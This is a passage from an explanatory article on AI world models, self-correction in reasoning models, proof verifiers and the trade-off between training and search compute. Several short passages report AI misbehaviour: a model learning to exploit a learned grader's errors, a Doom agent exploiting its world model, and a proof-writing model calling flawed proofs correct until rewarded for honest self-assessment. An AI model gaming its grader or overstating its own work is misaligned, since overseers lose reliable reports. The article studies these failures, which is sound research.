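More recent models do better on web pages. In tests by Xiao and colleagues, a judging model scored how well each prediction captured an action's effect. WebWorld's largest version scored 71.0 out of 100, about the same as Claude Opus 4.1 at 71.3, while GPT-4o scored 59.5. WebWorld tends to predict results that favor the agent's chosen action, much as video models of robots show the gripper succeeding. If an agent uses such a model to check what clicking "Buy now" would do, the model may predict a successful purchase even when the click would fail.

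By November 2026, researchers were using language models to simulate much larger worlds. In *Memphis* (2026), GPT-6.1 Sol simulates everything around an agent under test, including shops, workers and traffic. Its instructions forbid it to skip a setback just because the agent's plan is good. The agent never consults the simulation before acting, so it uses the simulation for practice rather than to try out actions internally.

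Long rollouts can fail even when the predictions are sound. In *Debugging code world models*, Rahmani (2026) found that these models ran out of space on long programs and made many of their errors on text values. In a separate test of tracking a changing arrangement over many steps, most errors came from generating the wrong next command. When given the correct commands, the model tracked the arrangement accurately for a long time. WebDreamer's longer rollouts had a similar weakness.

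### Good routes from an incoherent map

A model can also make good predictions on ordinary tasks without a consistent picture of the world. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained language models on turn-by-turn directions for taxi journeys in Manhattan, without giving them a map. One model trained on shortest routes found the true shortest route for 97 per cent of new journeys, and almost every turn it predicted was legal.

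Checking one turn at a time can make a model look better than it is. Vafa and colleagues illustrated this with a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000. A program that picks columns at random, with no record of the board, makes a legal move in more than 99 per cent of positions because the columns are rarely full.

They therefore tested longer sequences. If two routes lead to the same corner and the destination is the same, the same onward routes should be open. On a scale from 0 to 1, the shortest-route model scored only 0.10 for treating such pairs alike. The street maps they reconstructed from the models' directions contained streets that could not exist. Maps reconstructed from correct directions with random mistakes added at the same rate were much less distorted, so the models' errors were not just random mistakes.

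They then forced the models to take detours by sometimes replacing the chosen turn with a random legal one. The table shows the percentage of journeys that still reached the destination by a valid route:

| Training routes | No detours | 1% of turns | 10% of turns | 50% of turns | 75% of turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 99 | 69 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Random wandering | 99 | 99 | 100 | 97 | 74 |

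The model trained on random wandering coped far better with detours, even though its reconstructed map also contained impossible streets, so an incoherent map does not always make an agent fragile. This model was larger and had about 30 times as many training routes, but size is unlikely to be the main reason it did better. Another model of the same size, trained on 31 million slightly varied shortest routes, succeeded only 52 per cent of the time with detours at 1 per cent of turns. Wandering probably helped because the model learned how to continue from places that efficient drivers never reach.

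These results are consistent with the theorem by Richens and colleagues, which applies only to agents that are competent at a wide range of goals. The shortest-route model was no longer competent after a few unexpected turns.

### Agents that are offered a simulator

WebDreamer's program makes the language model predict before every action. An agent could instead decide for itself when a prediction is worth having. Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026), in *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, offered nine models this choice in four tasks: crossing a frozen lake, navigating a building, moving objects with a robot arm, and Sokoban. The "world model" was an exact copy of the environment, so strictly speaking it was a sandbox, and inaccurate predictions can't explain the results. The table gives five of the nine, in per cent:

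| Model | Cases in which it used the simulator | Success without access | Success with access |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 18 | 40 | 36 |
| GPT-5-mini | 61 | 41 | 43 |
| GPT-5 | 21 | 47 | 48 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 99.6 | 35 | 27 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 22 | 37 | 33 |

Six of the nine models did worse when they had access to the simulator, one did equally well, and the two GPT-5 models improved. GPT-5 improved mainly on two tasks. On the frozen lake, where a wrong step means falling in, its success rate rose from 77 to 89 per cent. When Qian and colleagues instructed the models to simulate before acting, average performance fell on every task.

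Agents often kept simulating and replanning without making progress. Attempts with many simulations tended to fail, though this may be partly because agents simulated more when a task was hard. Agents also tended to test only one guess. Qian and colleagues suggest having them propose several possibilities, simulate each and compare the results. WebDreamer's program already enforces a similar procedure.

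Systems that build simulation into the agent's routine have had more success. *MCP-Cosmos* (2026) describes an agent that drafts a series of calls to other programs, simulates the replies and revises the draft before running it. According to the survey *Agentic World Modeling* (2026), the calls succeeded more often and their details were more accurate with this method on more than 20 tasks.

Qian and colleagues tested models that are no longer the most capable, and they did not test Claude or Gemini. The GPT-5 models showed small gains, which may mean that stronger agents make better use of a simulator. But the experiment shows that an agent with access to perfect foresight can still act without it, or consult it and choose badly.

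## Reasoning models that check and correct their own answers

A web agent tests an action by predicting its effects, while a reasoning model working on a mathematics problem usually tests a candidate solution by checking whether it is correct. A wrong draft does no harm if the model detects the mistake before giving its answer.

Suppose the model has to find two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,051. In its chain of thought, it might write that 8,051 is just under 90 × 90, try 87 × 93, get 8,091, and write that this is too large. It could then go back and try 83 × 97, which gives 8,051. Researchers call this return to an earlier point *backtracking*. The model can do this because everything it has written remains part of its input, so it can continue from any earlier line.

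This checking closely resembles an internal trial. The model generates a candidate answer, works out what would follow if it were correct, and compares the result with what the problem requires. Only experiments on the chain of thought can settle whether the written check determines the answer.

### Rewarding the right answer

Reinforcement learning can strengthen this kind of checking even if nobody shows the model how to check. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes an experimental model called R1-Zero that learned from questions in mathematics, coding and logic. Each question went through three steps:

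1. The model wrote 16 attempts, each with its working and a final answer.
2. A program marked them. It compared mathematical answers with the known answer and ran computer code against test cases. It also rewarded attempts that put the working and the answer in the right places.
3. Training made the text of above-average attempts more probable and the text of below-average attempts less probable.

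The adjustment for each attempt depends on its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If 4 of the 16 answers are right and the format rewards are equal, each right attempt gets +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If 15 are right, the wrong attempt gets −3.87. If all 16 are right or all are wrong, the model learns nothing from the question.

Over about 5.3 million training attempts, R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition with numerical answers, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. It reached 86.7 per cent when the researchers took the most common of several answers to each problem. Its written reasoning grew much longer, and it began to check results and try alternative approaches. Partway through training, it suddenly began using the word "wait" much more often. In one example, it was solving an equation with nested square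 roots, reached a fourth-degree equation, wrote "wait" several times and started again from the original equation.

The reward didn't depend on whether the model checked its answers. Checking presumably became more common because attempts that included it were right more often. But training reinforces a successful attempt as a whole, including any useless checks in it, so the number of times a model writes "wait" is weak evidence of how well it checks.

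DeepSeek did not use a neural network to grade the reasoning tasks, because a model in large-scale training can learn to exploit the grader's errors. The Doom agent similarly exploited errors in its world model when it learned to make fireballs vanish. DeepSeek did use learned graders to train the finished R1 model on general tasks such as writing, but only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because longer training with them risked the same problem.

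### The arithmetic of revision

A model that reviews its answers can also replace a right answer with a wrong one. Let *a* be the accuracy of its first answers, *f* the share of wrong answers that it fixes, and *b* the share of right answers that it breaks. Then

accuracy after revision = *a* + (1 − *a*)*f* − *ab*.

Revision raises accuracy only if (1 − *a*)*f* is greater than *ab*, where *a* is the model's initial accuracy, *f* is the share of wrong answers it fixes and *b* is the share of right answers it breaks. Suppose a model gets 700 of 1,000 questions right, then fixes 20 per cent of its wrong answers and breaks 10 per cent of its right ones. It gains 60 right answers and loses 70, so its accuracy falls from 70 to 69 per cent, even though it is twice as likely to fix a wrong answer as to break a right one.

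The same rates would raise a weaker model's accuracy from 50 to 55 per cent. Revision has to be more careful when the first answers are better, because there are fewer mistakes to fix and more right answers to spoil. For revision to raise accuracy, *f* has to be more than 2.3 times *b* when the first answers are 70 per cent accurate, and more than 19 times *b* when they are 95 per cent accurate.

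Further rounds don't necessarily help. If *f* and *b* stay the same, accuracy moves towards *f*/(*f* + *b*) wherever it starts. In this example, that is 67 per cent.

### Revision that made answers worse

In 2023, several papers reported that language models could improve their reasoning by reviewing it. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, found that some of these gains depended on using the answer key to decide when to stop revising. Revision stopped once the answer was right, so the model could not change a right answer to a wrong one. With *b* set to zero, revision can only help, but this method requires already knowing the right answer.

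Huang and colleagues therefore tested *intrinsic self-correction*, in which a model revises its answer without feedback from outside itself. The model answered a question, reviewed its answer, and then answered again. The table gives accuracy in per cent on school mathematics problems and on multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge:

| Model and test | First answer | After one review | After two reviews | With the answer key |
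|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, mathematics | 75.9 | 75.1 | 74.7 | 84.3 |
| GPT-3.5, everyday knowledge | 75.8 | 38.1 | 41.8 | 89.7 |
| GPT-4, mathematics | 95.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 | 97.5 |
| GPT-4, everyday knowledge | 82.0 | 79.5 | 80.0 | 85.5 |

The GPT-4 tests used only 200 questions each, so the first drop in mathematics amounts to eight answers. But GPT-4-Turbo and Llama-2 also got worse, and rewording the request for a review did not prevent this. Llama-2's mathematics score fell from 62 to 36.5 per cent after two reviews.

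Huang and colleagues concluded that the models could not judge whether their own reasoning was correct. In the multiple-choice test, the wrong options often looked relevant, and asking GPT-3.5 to review its answer may have led it to choose one of them. *Are You Sure?* (2023) also found that models became less accurate when someone challenged their answers. Other research from the period, summarised in *Can Language Models Perform Robust Reasoning in Chain-of-thought Prompting with Noisy Rationales?* (2024), found that models could not reliably locate mistakes even in simple and unambiguous cases.

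Some other apparent gains came from unfair comparisons. In one method, several copies of a model debate a problem. With nine responses, debate scored 83.0 per cent on the mathematics test, but taking the most common of nine independent answers scored 88.2 per cent. In a constrained writing task, revision raised the score from 53.0 to 61.1 with an earlier paper's instructions. When Huang and colleagues stated the requirements clearly at the start, the first draft scored 81.8 and revision lowered the score to 75.1.

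Kaya Stechly, Karthik Valmeekam and Subbarao Kambhampati found a similar pattern in planning problems and puzzles. GPT-4's performance fell sharply when it criticised its own solutions, but improved when a conventional program checked them. Most of the improvement remained even when the program gave no detailed criticism and GPT-4 simply tried again. The program evidently helped mainly by reliably rejecting wrong solutions.

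### Training for correction

If the trouble is poor judgement, training might improve it. Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, first tried having Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash imitate examples of revision. The table shows the results on competition-style mathematics problems, with every figure a percentage of all problems:

| Training | Right first time | Right after revision | Fixed | Broken |
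|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6 | 41.4 | 4.6 | 15.8 |
| Its own successful corrections | 55.4 | 41.2 | 5.4 | 19.6 |
| Wrong answers paired with right ones | 52.4 | 54.2 | 5.4 | 3.6 |
| The same, plus right answers left alone | 55.0 | 55.0 | 0 | 0 |

Before training, the model corrected about 10 per cent of its wrong answers and made 30 per cent of its right ones wrong. Imitating successful corrections taught it to change answers, but not when to change them. In the last row, it learned never to turn a right answer wrong or a wrong answer right, which made the second attempt pointless.

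Another weakness of imitation is that the examples contain the model's old mistakes, while training changes which mistakes it makes. Kumar and colleagues found that as training went on, the model got better at correcting a fixed set of old answers but worse at correcting its new ones.

The SCoRe method uses reinforcement learning on answers the model generates during training. The first stage rewards correct second answers while keeping first answers close to those of the original model. This stops the model from learning to give its best answer immediately and then repeat it. The second stage trains both attempts and adds a bonus for improvement between them. Training requires an answer key to calculate rewards, but the trained model revises its answers without one.

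With SCoRe training, the model's second answers were 4.4 percentage points more accurate than its first, whereas without it they were 11.2 points less accurate. In one example, the model was asked for the remainder when 4 × 6 × 8 is divided by 7. It first multiplied the numbers to get 192 and wrongly gave the remainder as 1. On its second attempt, it replaced 8 with its remainder, 1, which left 24 and the correct answer, 3. Using a different method made the model less likely to repeat its mistake.

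### A verifier for proofs

Checking an answer against a key can't show whether the reasoning behind it is sound. A pupil who simplifies 16/64 by crossing out both sixes gets the correct answer, 1/4, by an invalid method. A program that marks only the answer would give full credit. Many mathematical problems require a proof instead, so there is no final number to compare.

In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a language model, the *verifier*, to judge proofs written in ordinary mathematical prose. Experts scored sample proofs 1 if they were complete and rigorous, 0.5 if they had minor errors or gaps, and 0 if they were fundamentally flawed. The verifier learned to list each proof's problems and predict the score experts would give it.

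A verifier could earn this reward by giving a bad proof the right score, even if it invented the faults it listed. Shao and colleagues therefore trained another model to check whether the faults were real and justified the score. With this check added to the reward, the average quality of the verifier's analyses, as rated by the checking model, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the verifier's scores remained as accurate as before.

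They then trained a model to write proofs. When they first asked it to write a proof and assess it in one go, it tended to call the proof correct even when the verifier easily found mistakes. The new reward gave a weight of 0.76 to the proof's score and 0.24 to the accuracy of the self-assessment. If the analysis is otherwise sound, the extreme cases are:

| Verifier's score for the proof | Model's own score | Reward |
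|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

Reporting a failure therefore earns more reward than hiding it, though less than finding a correct proof. A model that can recognise its mistakes can earn more reward by fixing them before it finishes. But the reward relies on a learned judge, which *DeepSeek-R1* had avoided for reasoning tasks. To help the judge keep up with the model, Shao and colleagues repeatedly retrained it on new proofs, especially ones whose faults were hard to spot.

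For the hardest problems, the finished model wrote 64 proofs and assessed each one 64 times. It then used the criticisms to revise the best proofs, and repeated this until a proof passed all 64 assessments, for up to 16 rounds. Human experts marked the results. The model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an American undergraduate competition in which the best human score was 90.

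The same model wrote and assessed the proofs, so it received no outside feedback while working. When it failed to solve a problem, it could usually identify what was wrong with its proof. *Pessimistic Verification for Open Ended Math Questions* (2025) cites a September 2025 paper by another team, who won gold at the same Olympiad with a procedure for checking and refining proofs that can be used with different models.

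These results supersede the general claim in the 2023 title, which the word "yet" had limited to models of the time. Huang and colleagues had tested models that weren't trained to check their work. Their mathematics test would also be a poor measure of progress now, because GPT-4 already got 95.5 per cent of it right on the first attempt. At that level, revising answers raises the score only if a model is more than 21 times as likely to fix a wrong answer as to break a right one. Shao and colleagues used a harder test, 31 problems shortlisted for the 2024 Olympiad. The average quality of the proofs, as judged by their verifier, rose substantially as they allowed the model more revisions, up to eight attempts in all.

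### When checking is easier than solving

Huang and colleagues asked why a model that can correct its answer doesn't give the right one in the first place. One reason is that some solutions are much easier to check than to find. Finding the factors of 8,051 may take many attempts, but checking 83 × 97 takes one multiplication. Similarly, a program can check whether a proposed plan reaches the goal by following it step by step.

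A small change in the question can remove this advantage. Anyone with a map can check that a route leads to the station. To check that it is the *shortest* route, they have to rule out all the others, which may be as much work as finding the shortest one. Checking also fails if the model has misread the question, because it will probably misread it again when it reviews the answer.

When most candidate answers are wrong, even a fairly good checker can pass more wrong answers than right ones. Suppose 10 of a model's 100 proofs are right, and the checker passes all of these but also 18 of the 90 wrong ones (20 per cent). Only 36 per cent of the 28 proofs it passes are right. If each proof has to pass three independent checks, fewer than one wrong proof gets through on average, and about 93 per cent of those that pass are right. This is why assessing a proof 64 times is appealing. But if the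 18 wrong proofs all contain an error that the checker never detects, they will pass every further check. How much a model gains from more attempts and checks therefore depends partly on how varied its errors are.

*Lean*, a programming language for mathematics, avoids this problem. After someone writes a theorem and its proof in Lean's formal language, a program checks every step against fixed rules, so the result doesn't depend on the model's judgment or on how convincing the proof sounds. The program may reject a sound idea because the proof leaves out a step, but a proof that passes establishes the formal statement.

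That statement can differ from the intended one. Suppose someone wants to prove that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, a famous conjecture, but accidentally writes "two whole numbers" instead of "two primes". Lean will accept an easy proof of this trivial fact. People, or a model, still have to judge whether the formal statement matches the intended one.

### Judging research proposals

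Many decisions, such as which research project to pursue, have no answer key. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether language models can judge AI safety research proposals. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored 135 proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6. They first scored the proposals alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

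The test uses 92 pairs of proposals. In each pair, one researcher, after discussion, scored one proposal at least two points higher than the other on a five-point scale and was strongly confident. Scores from researchers outside that discussion favoured the same proposal 77 per cent of the time. The models favoured it between about 41 per cent of the time and 60 per cent, the result for Claude Fable 5. Guessing would give 50 per cent. With so few pairs, each model's result is uncertain by about 10 percentage points either way.

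Before discussion, researchers agreed with each other only 53 per cent of the time on which proposal for a given question they preferred, so the human judgements were themselves unreliable. The models also answered without discussion, so the comparison with the human figure is not quite fair.

More reasoning helped Fable 5, which scored 48 per cent at its lowest effort setting and 60 per cent at its highest. Of the five models tested at different effort settings, only Fable 5 improved both at comparing proposals and at scoring them one at a time. Some of the models' errors were systematic. Swapping the order of two proposals changed the models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. The models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that prompted it, despite instructions not to. Fable 5 got 69 per cent right on the 74 pairs written for different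 questions, which implies that it got only about four of the other 18 right. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, the models' accuracy on those 18 pairs rose by 17 percentage points.

Baig and colleagues point out that Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance on this test of judgement, although both were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents.

Models do much better on questions that an experiment can answer. *TasteVal* (2026) tested their judgement about experiments with measurable outcomes, and the best model exceeded the expert baseline. In Chen, Wen and Kirchner's *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, AI agents looked for training methods to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in language models, such as deception. On benchmarks, the strongest methods significantly reduced the failures they targeted.

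The difference also appears outside AI research. In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (2026), Hall and Myers compared models with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies but mostly failed to choose better questions. In *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* (2026), frmsaul argues that AI could take over safety research tasks whose results are easy to measure, while people decide which measurements are worth improving. Improving at the measurable tasks won't necessarily make a model better at that choice, because a high benchmark score doesn't show that the benchmark measures something important.

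## Spending compute on training or on search

The model that reached the gold-medal standard by writing 64 proofs and assessing each one 64 times made 4,096 assessments in its first round alone, and it has to do as much again for the next problem. Its designers could instead have trained it for longer, in the hope that its first proof would be right more often. Researchers compare the two options by their *compute*, the total number of arithmetic operations a computer performs. Extra training uses a lot of compute once and helps with every later problem, while extra search uses little at first but has to be repeated for each problem.

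### An exchange rate for Hex

In Hex, two players take turns placing tokens on a diamond-shaped board, and the first to connect their two sides wins. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, chose Hex because a larger board makes the game harder without changing the rules. Jones trained about 200 versions of AlphaZero on boards from 3×3 to 9×9. The smallest had a single neuron, and the largest had eight layers of 1,024 neurons each. Jones saved 2,800 snapshots during training and played them against each other, with 1,024 games per pair. Jones used the results to rate each snapshot on the Elo scale, where a player with a 200-point lead wins about three games in four.

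During training, every program searched 64 nodes per move. Jones then tested snapshots trained on the 9×9 board with searches of one to 512 nodes. A snapshot with less training could match a better-trained one by searching more. Each tenfold increase in training compute reduced the search compute needed for the same strength about 15-fold. This reduction could continue only down to a one-node search, in which the program in effect plays its network's first choice.

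Jones had expected search to need much less compute than training for the same gain in strength, and was surprised that one could so easily replace the other. Jones's eventual explanation was that search has to improve only the current move, while training has to improve play in every position that might come up. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) reports that playing strength also grows predictably with training compute in Connect Four and Pentago, but the exchange rate between training and search comes from one fairly simple game.

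### When extra training pays for itself

If training costs *T* and each use costs *s*, then *n* uses cost *T* + *ns* altogether. A version with more training and less search becomes cheaper when *n* passes

(*T*<sub>2</sub> − *T*<sub>1</sub>) / (*s*<sub>1</sub> − *s*<sub>2</sub>).

Suppose Hex program A trained with 10<sup>15</sup> operations and searches 60 nodes per move. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022) puts the cost of a node at about 4.12 million operations for one of Jones's agents, so a move costs 247 million. Program B had ten times the training. At Jones's exchange rate it plays equally well with a fifteenth of the search, or 16.5 million operations per move. The table gives the total cost in units of 10<sup>15</sup> operations:

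| Moves played | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1.2 | 10.0 |
| 39 million | 10.6 | 10.6 |
| 1 billion | 248 | 26.5 |

B uses less total compute than A after 39 million moves, or about a million long games. A therefore suits someone who wants a few thousand games, and B suits a popular games website.

An option between A and B may be better than either. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* considers a trade-off in which increasing training compute by *β* factors of ten reduces the compute needed in use by *α* factors of ten. Reaching a given performance with the least total compute then means spending a share *α*/(*α* + *β*) of it on training. In Hex, *β* is 1 and *α* is 1.18, so training should take 54 per cent. For 39 million moves, this means training with about 3 × 10<sup>15</sup> operations and searching 16 nodes per move, which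 uses 5.6 units in total, roughly half as much as A or B. The formula applies only where the trade-off holds, and Epoch AI's *Train Once, Deploy Many* warns that it often holds over only a few orders of magnitude. The formula also ignores delay, which matters when a robot must act before it reaches a ledge.

### Turning past searches into a reflex

Training can replace search because it can store the results of earlier searches. DeepMind (2017) described AlphaGo Zero, the forerunner of AlphaZero, as its own teacher. It learned Go by playing against itself, using a search of 1,600 simulations to choose each move. Its network then learned to reproduce the search's results, as MuZero's does.

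Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, measured how much AlphaGo Zero's network had learned after 40 days and 29 million games. With five seconds of search per move, the program had a rating of 5,185. When it played the network's first choice without searching, its rating was 3,055, close to the 3,144 of the earlier AlphaGo that used search to beat the European champion in 2015. By the usual Elo formula, though, the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the full program.

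A network can also learn from another program's searches. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) took the positions from 10 million online chess games and had Stockfish 16, a leading chess engine, estimate the chance of winning after each legal move. At 50 milliseconds per move, the 15.3 billion estimates would have taken one machine 8,864 days. Ruoss and colleagues then trained networks to predict the estimates from the position and the move. To play, a network scores every legal move and picks the best, without working out the position that each move leads to. It therefore rates moves much as Dennett's rat rates food by its smell.

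The table compares the largest network with other programs. The ratings come from a tournament among the programs, and the last column gives the percentage of 10,000 chess puzzles solved:

| Program | Search | Rating | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero, policy network only | None | 1,777 | 56.1 |
| AlphaZero | 400 simulations | 2,470 | 95.6 |
| Leela Chess Zero, policy network only | None | 2,292 | 88.6 |
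| Leela Chess Zero | 400 simulations | 2,858 | 99.6 |
| Ruoss and colleagues' network | None | 2,299 | 95.4 |
| Stockfish 16, as used for the estimates | 50 ms per legal move | 2,711 | 99.8 |

The network can't have memorised most of the puzzles, because only 1.3 per cent of their starting positions were in its training data. It earned a grandmaster-level rating of 2,895 in fast online games against people, but only 2,299 against other programs. Ruoss and colleagues suspect that programs exploit its occasional tactical mistakes more effectively, and that people tend to resign lost positions that programs would play on.

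Opponents in lost positions benefit from playing on against this network because it can fail to finish a won game. When several moves all score close to 100 per cent, it may start one winning plan and switch to another on the next turn, since it has no memory of the first. Ruoss and colleagues dealt with this by letting Stockfish choose among the top five moves when all five looked certain to win, so the network's online ratings include a little help from search.

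Developers of language models can make the same conversion. GovAI's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* distinguishes extra compute that serves a user's request from extra compute that produces better answers for training models. As *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) points out, without the training step the model gains nothing lasting from the extra compute, and it has to solve the same problem again the next time somebody asks.

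### Thinking longer or using a larger model

Developers often use extra training compute to make a language model larger. *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (Snell, Lee and colleagues, 2024) compared a small model with one about 14 times its size on competition-style mathematics problems. The larger model answered straight away, while the small one used extra compute while answering, either to revise its answers or to search among possible solutions with a verifier that rated each step.

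How much thinking the small model can afford depends on how heavily people will use it. Training takes about 6 operations per parameter (an adjustable number in the network) for each token, which is a word or part of a word. Producing an answer takes about 2 per parameter for each token. If the larger model has *M* times as many parameters, and *R* is the number of tokens the model will produce in use divided by the number it trained on, then for the same total cost the small model can multiply its compute per answer by

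*M* + 3(*M* − 1)/*R*.

With *M* at 14, the three levels of use that Snell and colleagues considered work out as follows:

| *R* | Compute per answer, compared with normal |
|---|---|
| 0.16 | 258 times |
| 0.79 | 63 times |
| 22 | 16 times |

When the small model has relatively few questions to answer, it can spend all the compute saved in training on those answers. Longer thinking by the small model generally did better in those cases and on easy and medium questions, while the larger model generally did better on hard questions and under heavy use. On the hardest questions, extra thinking helped very little, probably because the small model so rarely produced anything worth refining.

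The comparison somewhat favors the small model. Snell and colleagues had trained it specially to revise and check answers, and they did not also give the larger model extra compute when answering. They also judged each question's difficulty from 2,048 sample answers without counting the compute this took.

The next month, OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) introduced o1, the company's first reasoning model, with two curves showing that accuracy on the AIME rose with the compute spent on reinforcement learning and with the compute spent on thinking. With one answer per problem, o1 got 74 per cent right. Taking the most common of 64 answers raised this to 83 per cent, and choosing among 1,000 with a learned scorer raised it to 93 per cent. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* points out that the horizontal axes of both curves are logarithmic, so each further gain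 of the same size multiplied the compute needed.

### Many answers and one choice

If each attempt at a problem has a probability *p* of being right, the chance that at least one of *k* independent attempts is right is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>. A model with a 1 per cent chance of success per attempt has a 63 per cent chance of at least one success in 100 attempts and a 99.3 per cent chance in 500, but it is difficult to identify which attempts are right.

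Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, had a small Llama 3 model answer mathematics problems up to 10,000 times each. Between 100 and 10,000 attempts, the share of problems with at least one right answer rose from 82.9 to 98.4 per cent. The share for which they could pick out a right answer rose only from 40.5 to 41.4 per cent, even with the selection method that improved most. Choosing the most common answer can't find a right answer that turns up once in a hundred attempts, and the learned scorer they tried was little better.

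Brown and colleagues checked whether the rare right answers were lucky guesses, which no verifier could be expected to spot. They read the working behind 105 correct answers to a set of easier problems and found over 90 per cent of it sound. Extra attempts did help on software problems, where the researchers could run tests. Another model fixed 15.9 per cent of the bugs in SWE-bench Lite with one attempt and 56 per cent with 250, although 11.3 per cent of the problems had tests that gave inconsistent results.

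A developer who expects to sample many answers from a model should also train it differently. In *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026) fixed one compute budget for training and another for use, so that a model half the size could make twice as many attempts. The best choice was a much smaller model trained on far more text than the usual 20 tokens per parameter. All their models had fewer than a billion parameters, and they counted a problem as solved if any attempt was right, which assumes a perfect verifier.

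### What larger budgets buy in 2026

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, gave leading models far more tokens than tests usually allow. The table shows the average gain across six models released between May 2025 and March 2026:

| Test | Usual limit | Larger limit | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
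| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (work at a command line) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The two large gains varied widely between models, and FrontierMath contributed only 12 problems. On a set of hacking challenges, all ten models tested were still improving at 50 million tokens. Newer models did better with large budgets, mainly because they solved harder tasks and did so more reliably.

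These gains came partly from the same source as the rising curve in Brown and colleagues' experiment, since models could submit many answers and most of the tests required only one to be right. On Humanity's Last Exam, resubmitting added 25.2 points when the model received feedback on whether each answer was right, but only 9.3 points without that feedback.

*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) gives a rough estimate of this trade-off for language models by comparing models whose training compute differed by a factor of ten. To score 70 per cent on a set of difficult science questions, the models with less training compute needed 1.6 million tokens and the others 111,300. That is about 14 times as many, although the article gives the difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude, which would be 25 times. The ratio of 14 is close to Jones's 15,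 perhaps by coincidence. Smaller models use less compute per token, so the ratio in compute may well be lower. In every period studied, scores levelled off beyond a certain number of tokens, though on most tests that number has grown.

### When longer reasoning hurts

A token limit that is too low cuts the model off before it reaches an answer. In *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), raising the limit from 256 to 1,024 tokens improved 197 of 512 answers and harmed none. In another test, raising it from 1,024 to 4,096 improved none of 1,319 answers and harmed one.

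Beyond that point, more thinking can lower accuracy. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) found that each further stretch of reasoning helps less and eventually does harm. This can happen when a model finds the right answer and then switches to a wrong one, as *Thinking Long, but Short* (2026) describes. But the error can also come first, because a model that starts badly will often write more while trying to recover.

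*Lost in the Noise* (2026) compares five answers to the same question, so differences in question difficulty can't explain the link between length and accuracy. When the input contained misleading material, longer answers were less accurate on every test. Without such material, they were more accurate on two tests and less accurate on two others. A bad start could still make an answer both longer and less accurate, which could explain some of these results.

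How long a model can usefully think also depends on its training. *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (2025) found that the pattern varies between model families and attributed the differences to the final stages of training. Training can therefore make further search worthwhile as well as replace it.

### The same score with and without search

Ruoss and colleagues' network solved 95.4 per cent of the chess puzzles without search. AlphaZero solved 95.6 per cent with 400 simulations per move, so the scores alone are not enough to tell which program searched.

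Switching off AlphaZero's search reveals the difference, since its policy network alone solves only 56.1 per cent of the puzzles. But this works only if the search is a separate part of the program. A reasoning model's search, if it has one, is mixed in with everything else it writes, and the length of the text is a poor guide to how much searching it did. *Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early Detection of Reasoning Non-Convergence* (2026) found that one model's accuracy on two sets of mathematics problems barely changed beyond 256 tokens of thinking, which suggests that the working after that point seldom affected the answer.

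Like MuZero's policy network, Ruoss and colleagues' network might still look ahead within its layers. When they varied the number of layers but kept the number of parameters the same, networks with 8 or more layers solved about 80 per cent of a smaller set of puzzles, compared with 55 per cent for two layers and 41 per cent for four. Extra layers give a network more steps of calculation, which it could in principle use to follow a line of play.

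## Evidence of planning inside game-playing networks

Researchers have to examine a network's internal activity to find out whether it uses its layers to follow a line of play. Networks can play well without a built-in search procedure or world model. If such a network tests moves internally, it must have learned to do so in training. Some of the most detailed studies are of networks that play Sokoban and chess.

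### A Sokoban agent that gains from waiting

In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes around a small warehouse until each one is on a target. Boxes can't be pulled, so pushing one into a corner may make the level unsolvable.

In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained a model-free agent from rewards alone on levels with four boxes. Its network has a memory laid out like the board, with a block of numbers for every square, and updates this memory three times before each move. After a billion steps of practice, the agent solved 99 per cent of new levels, compared with 84 per cent for I2A, an earlier agent with a built-in world model.

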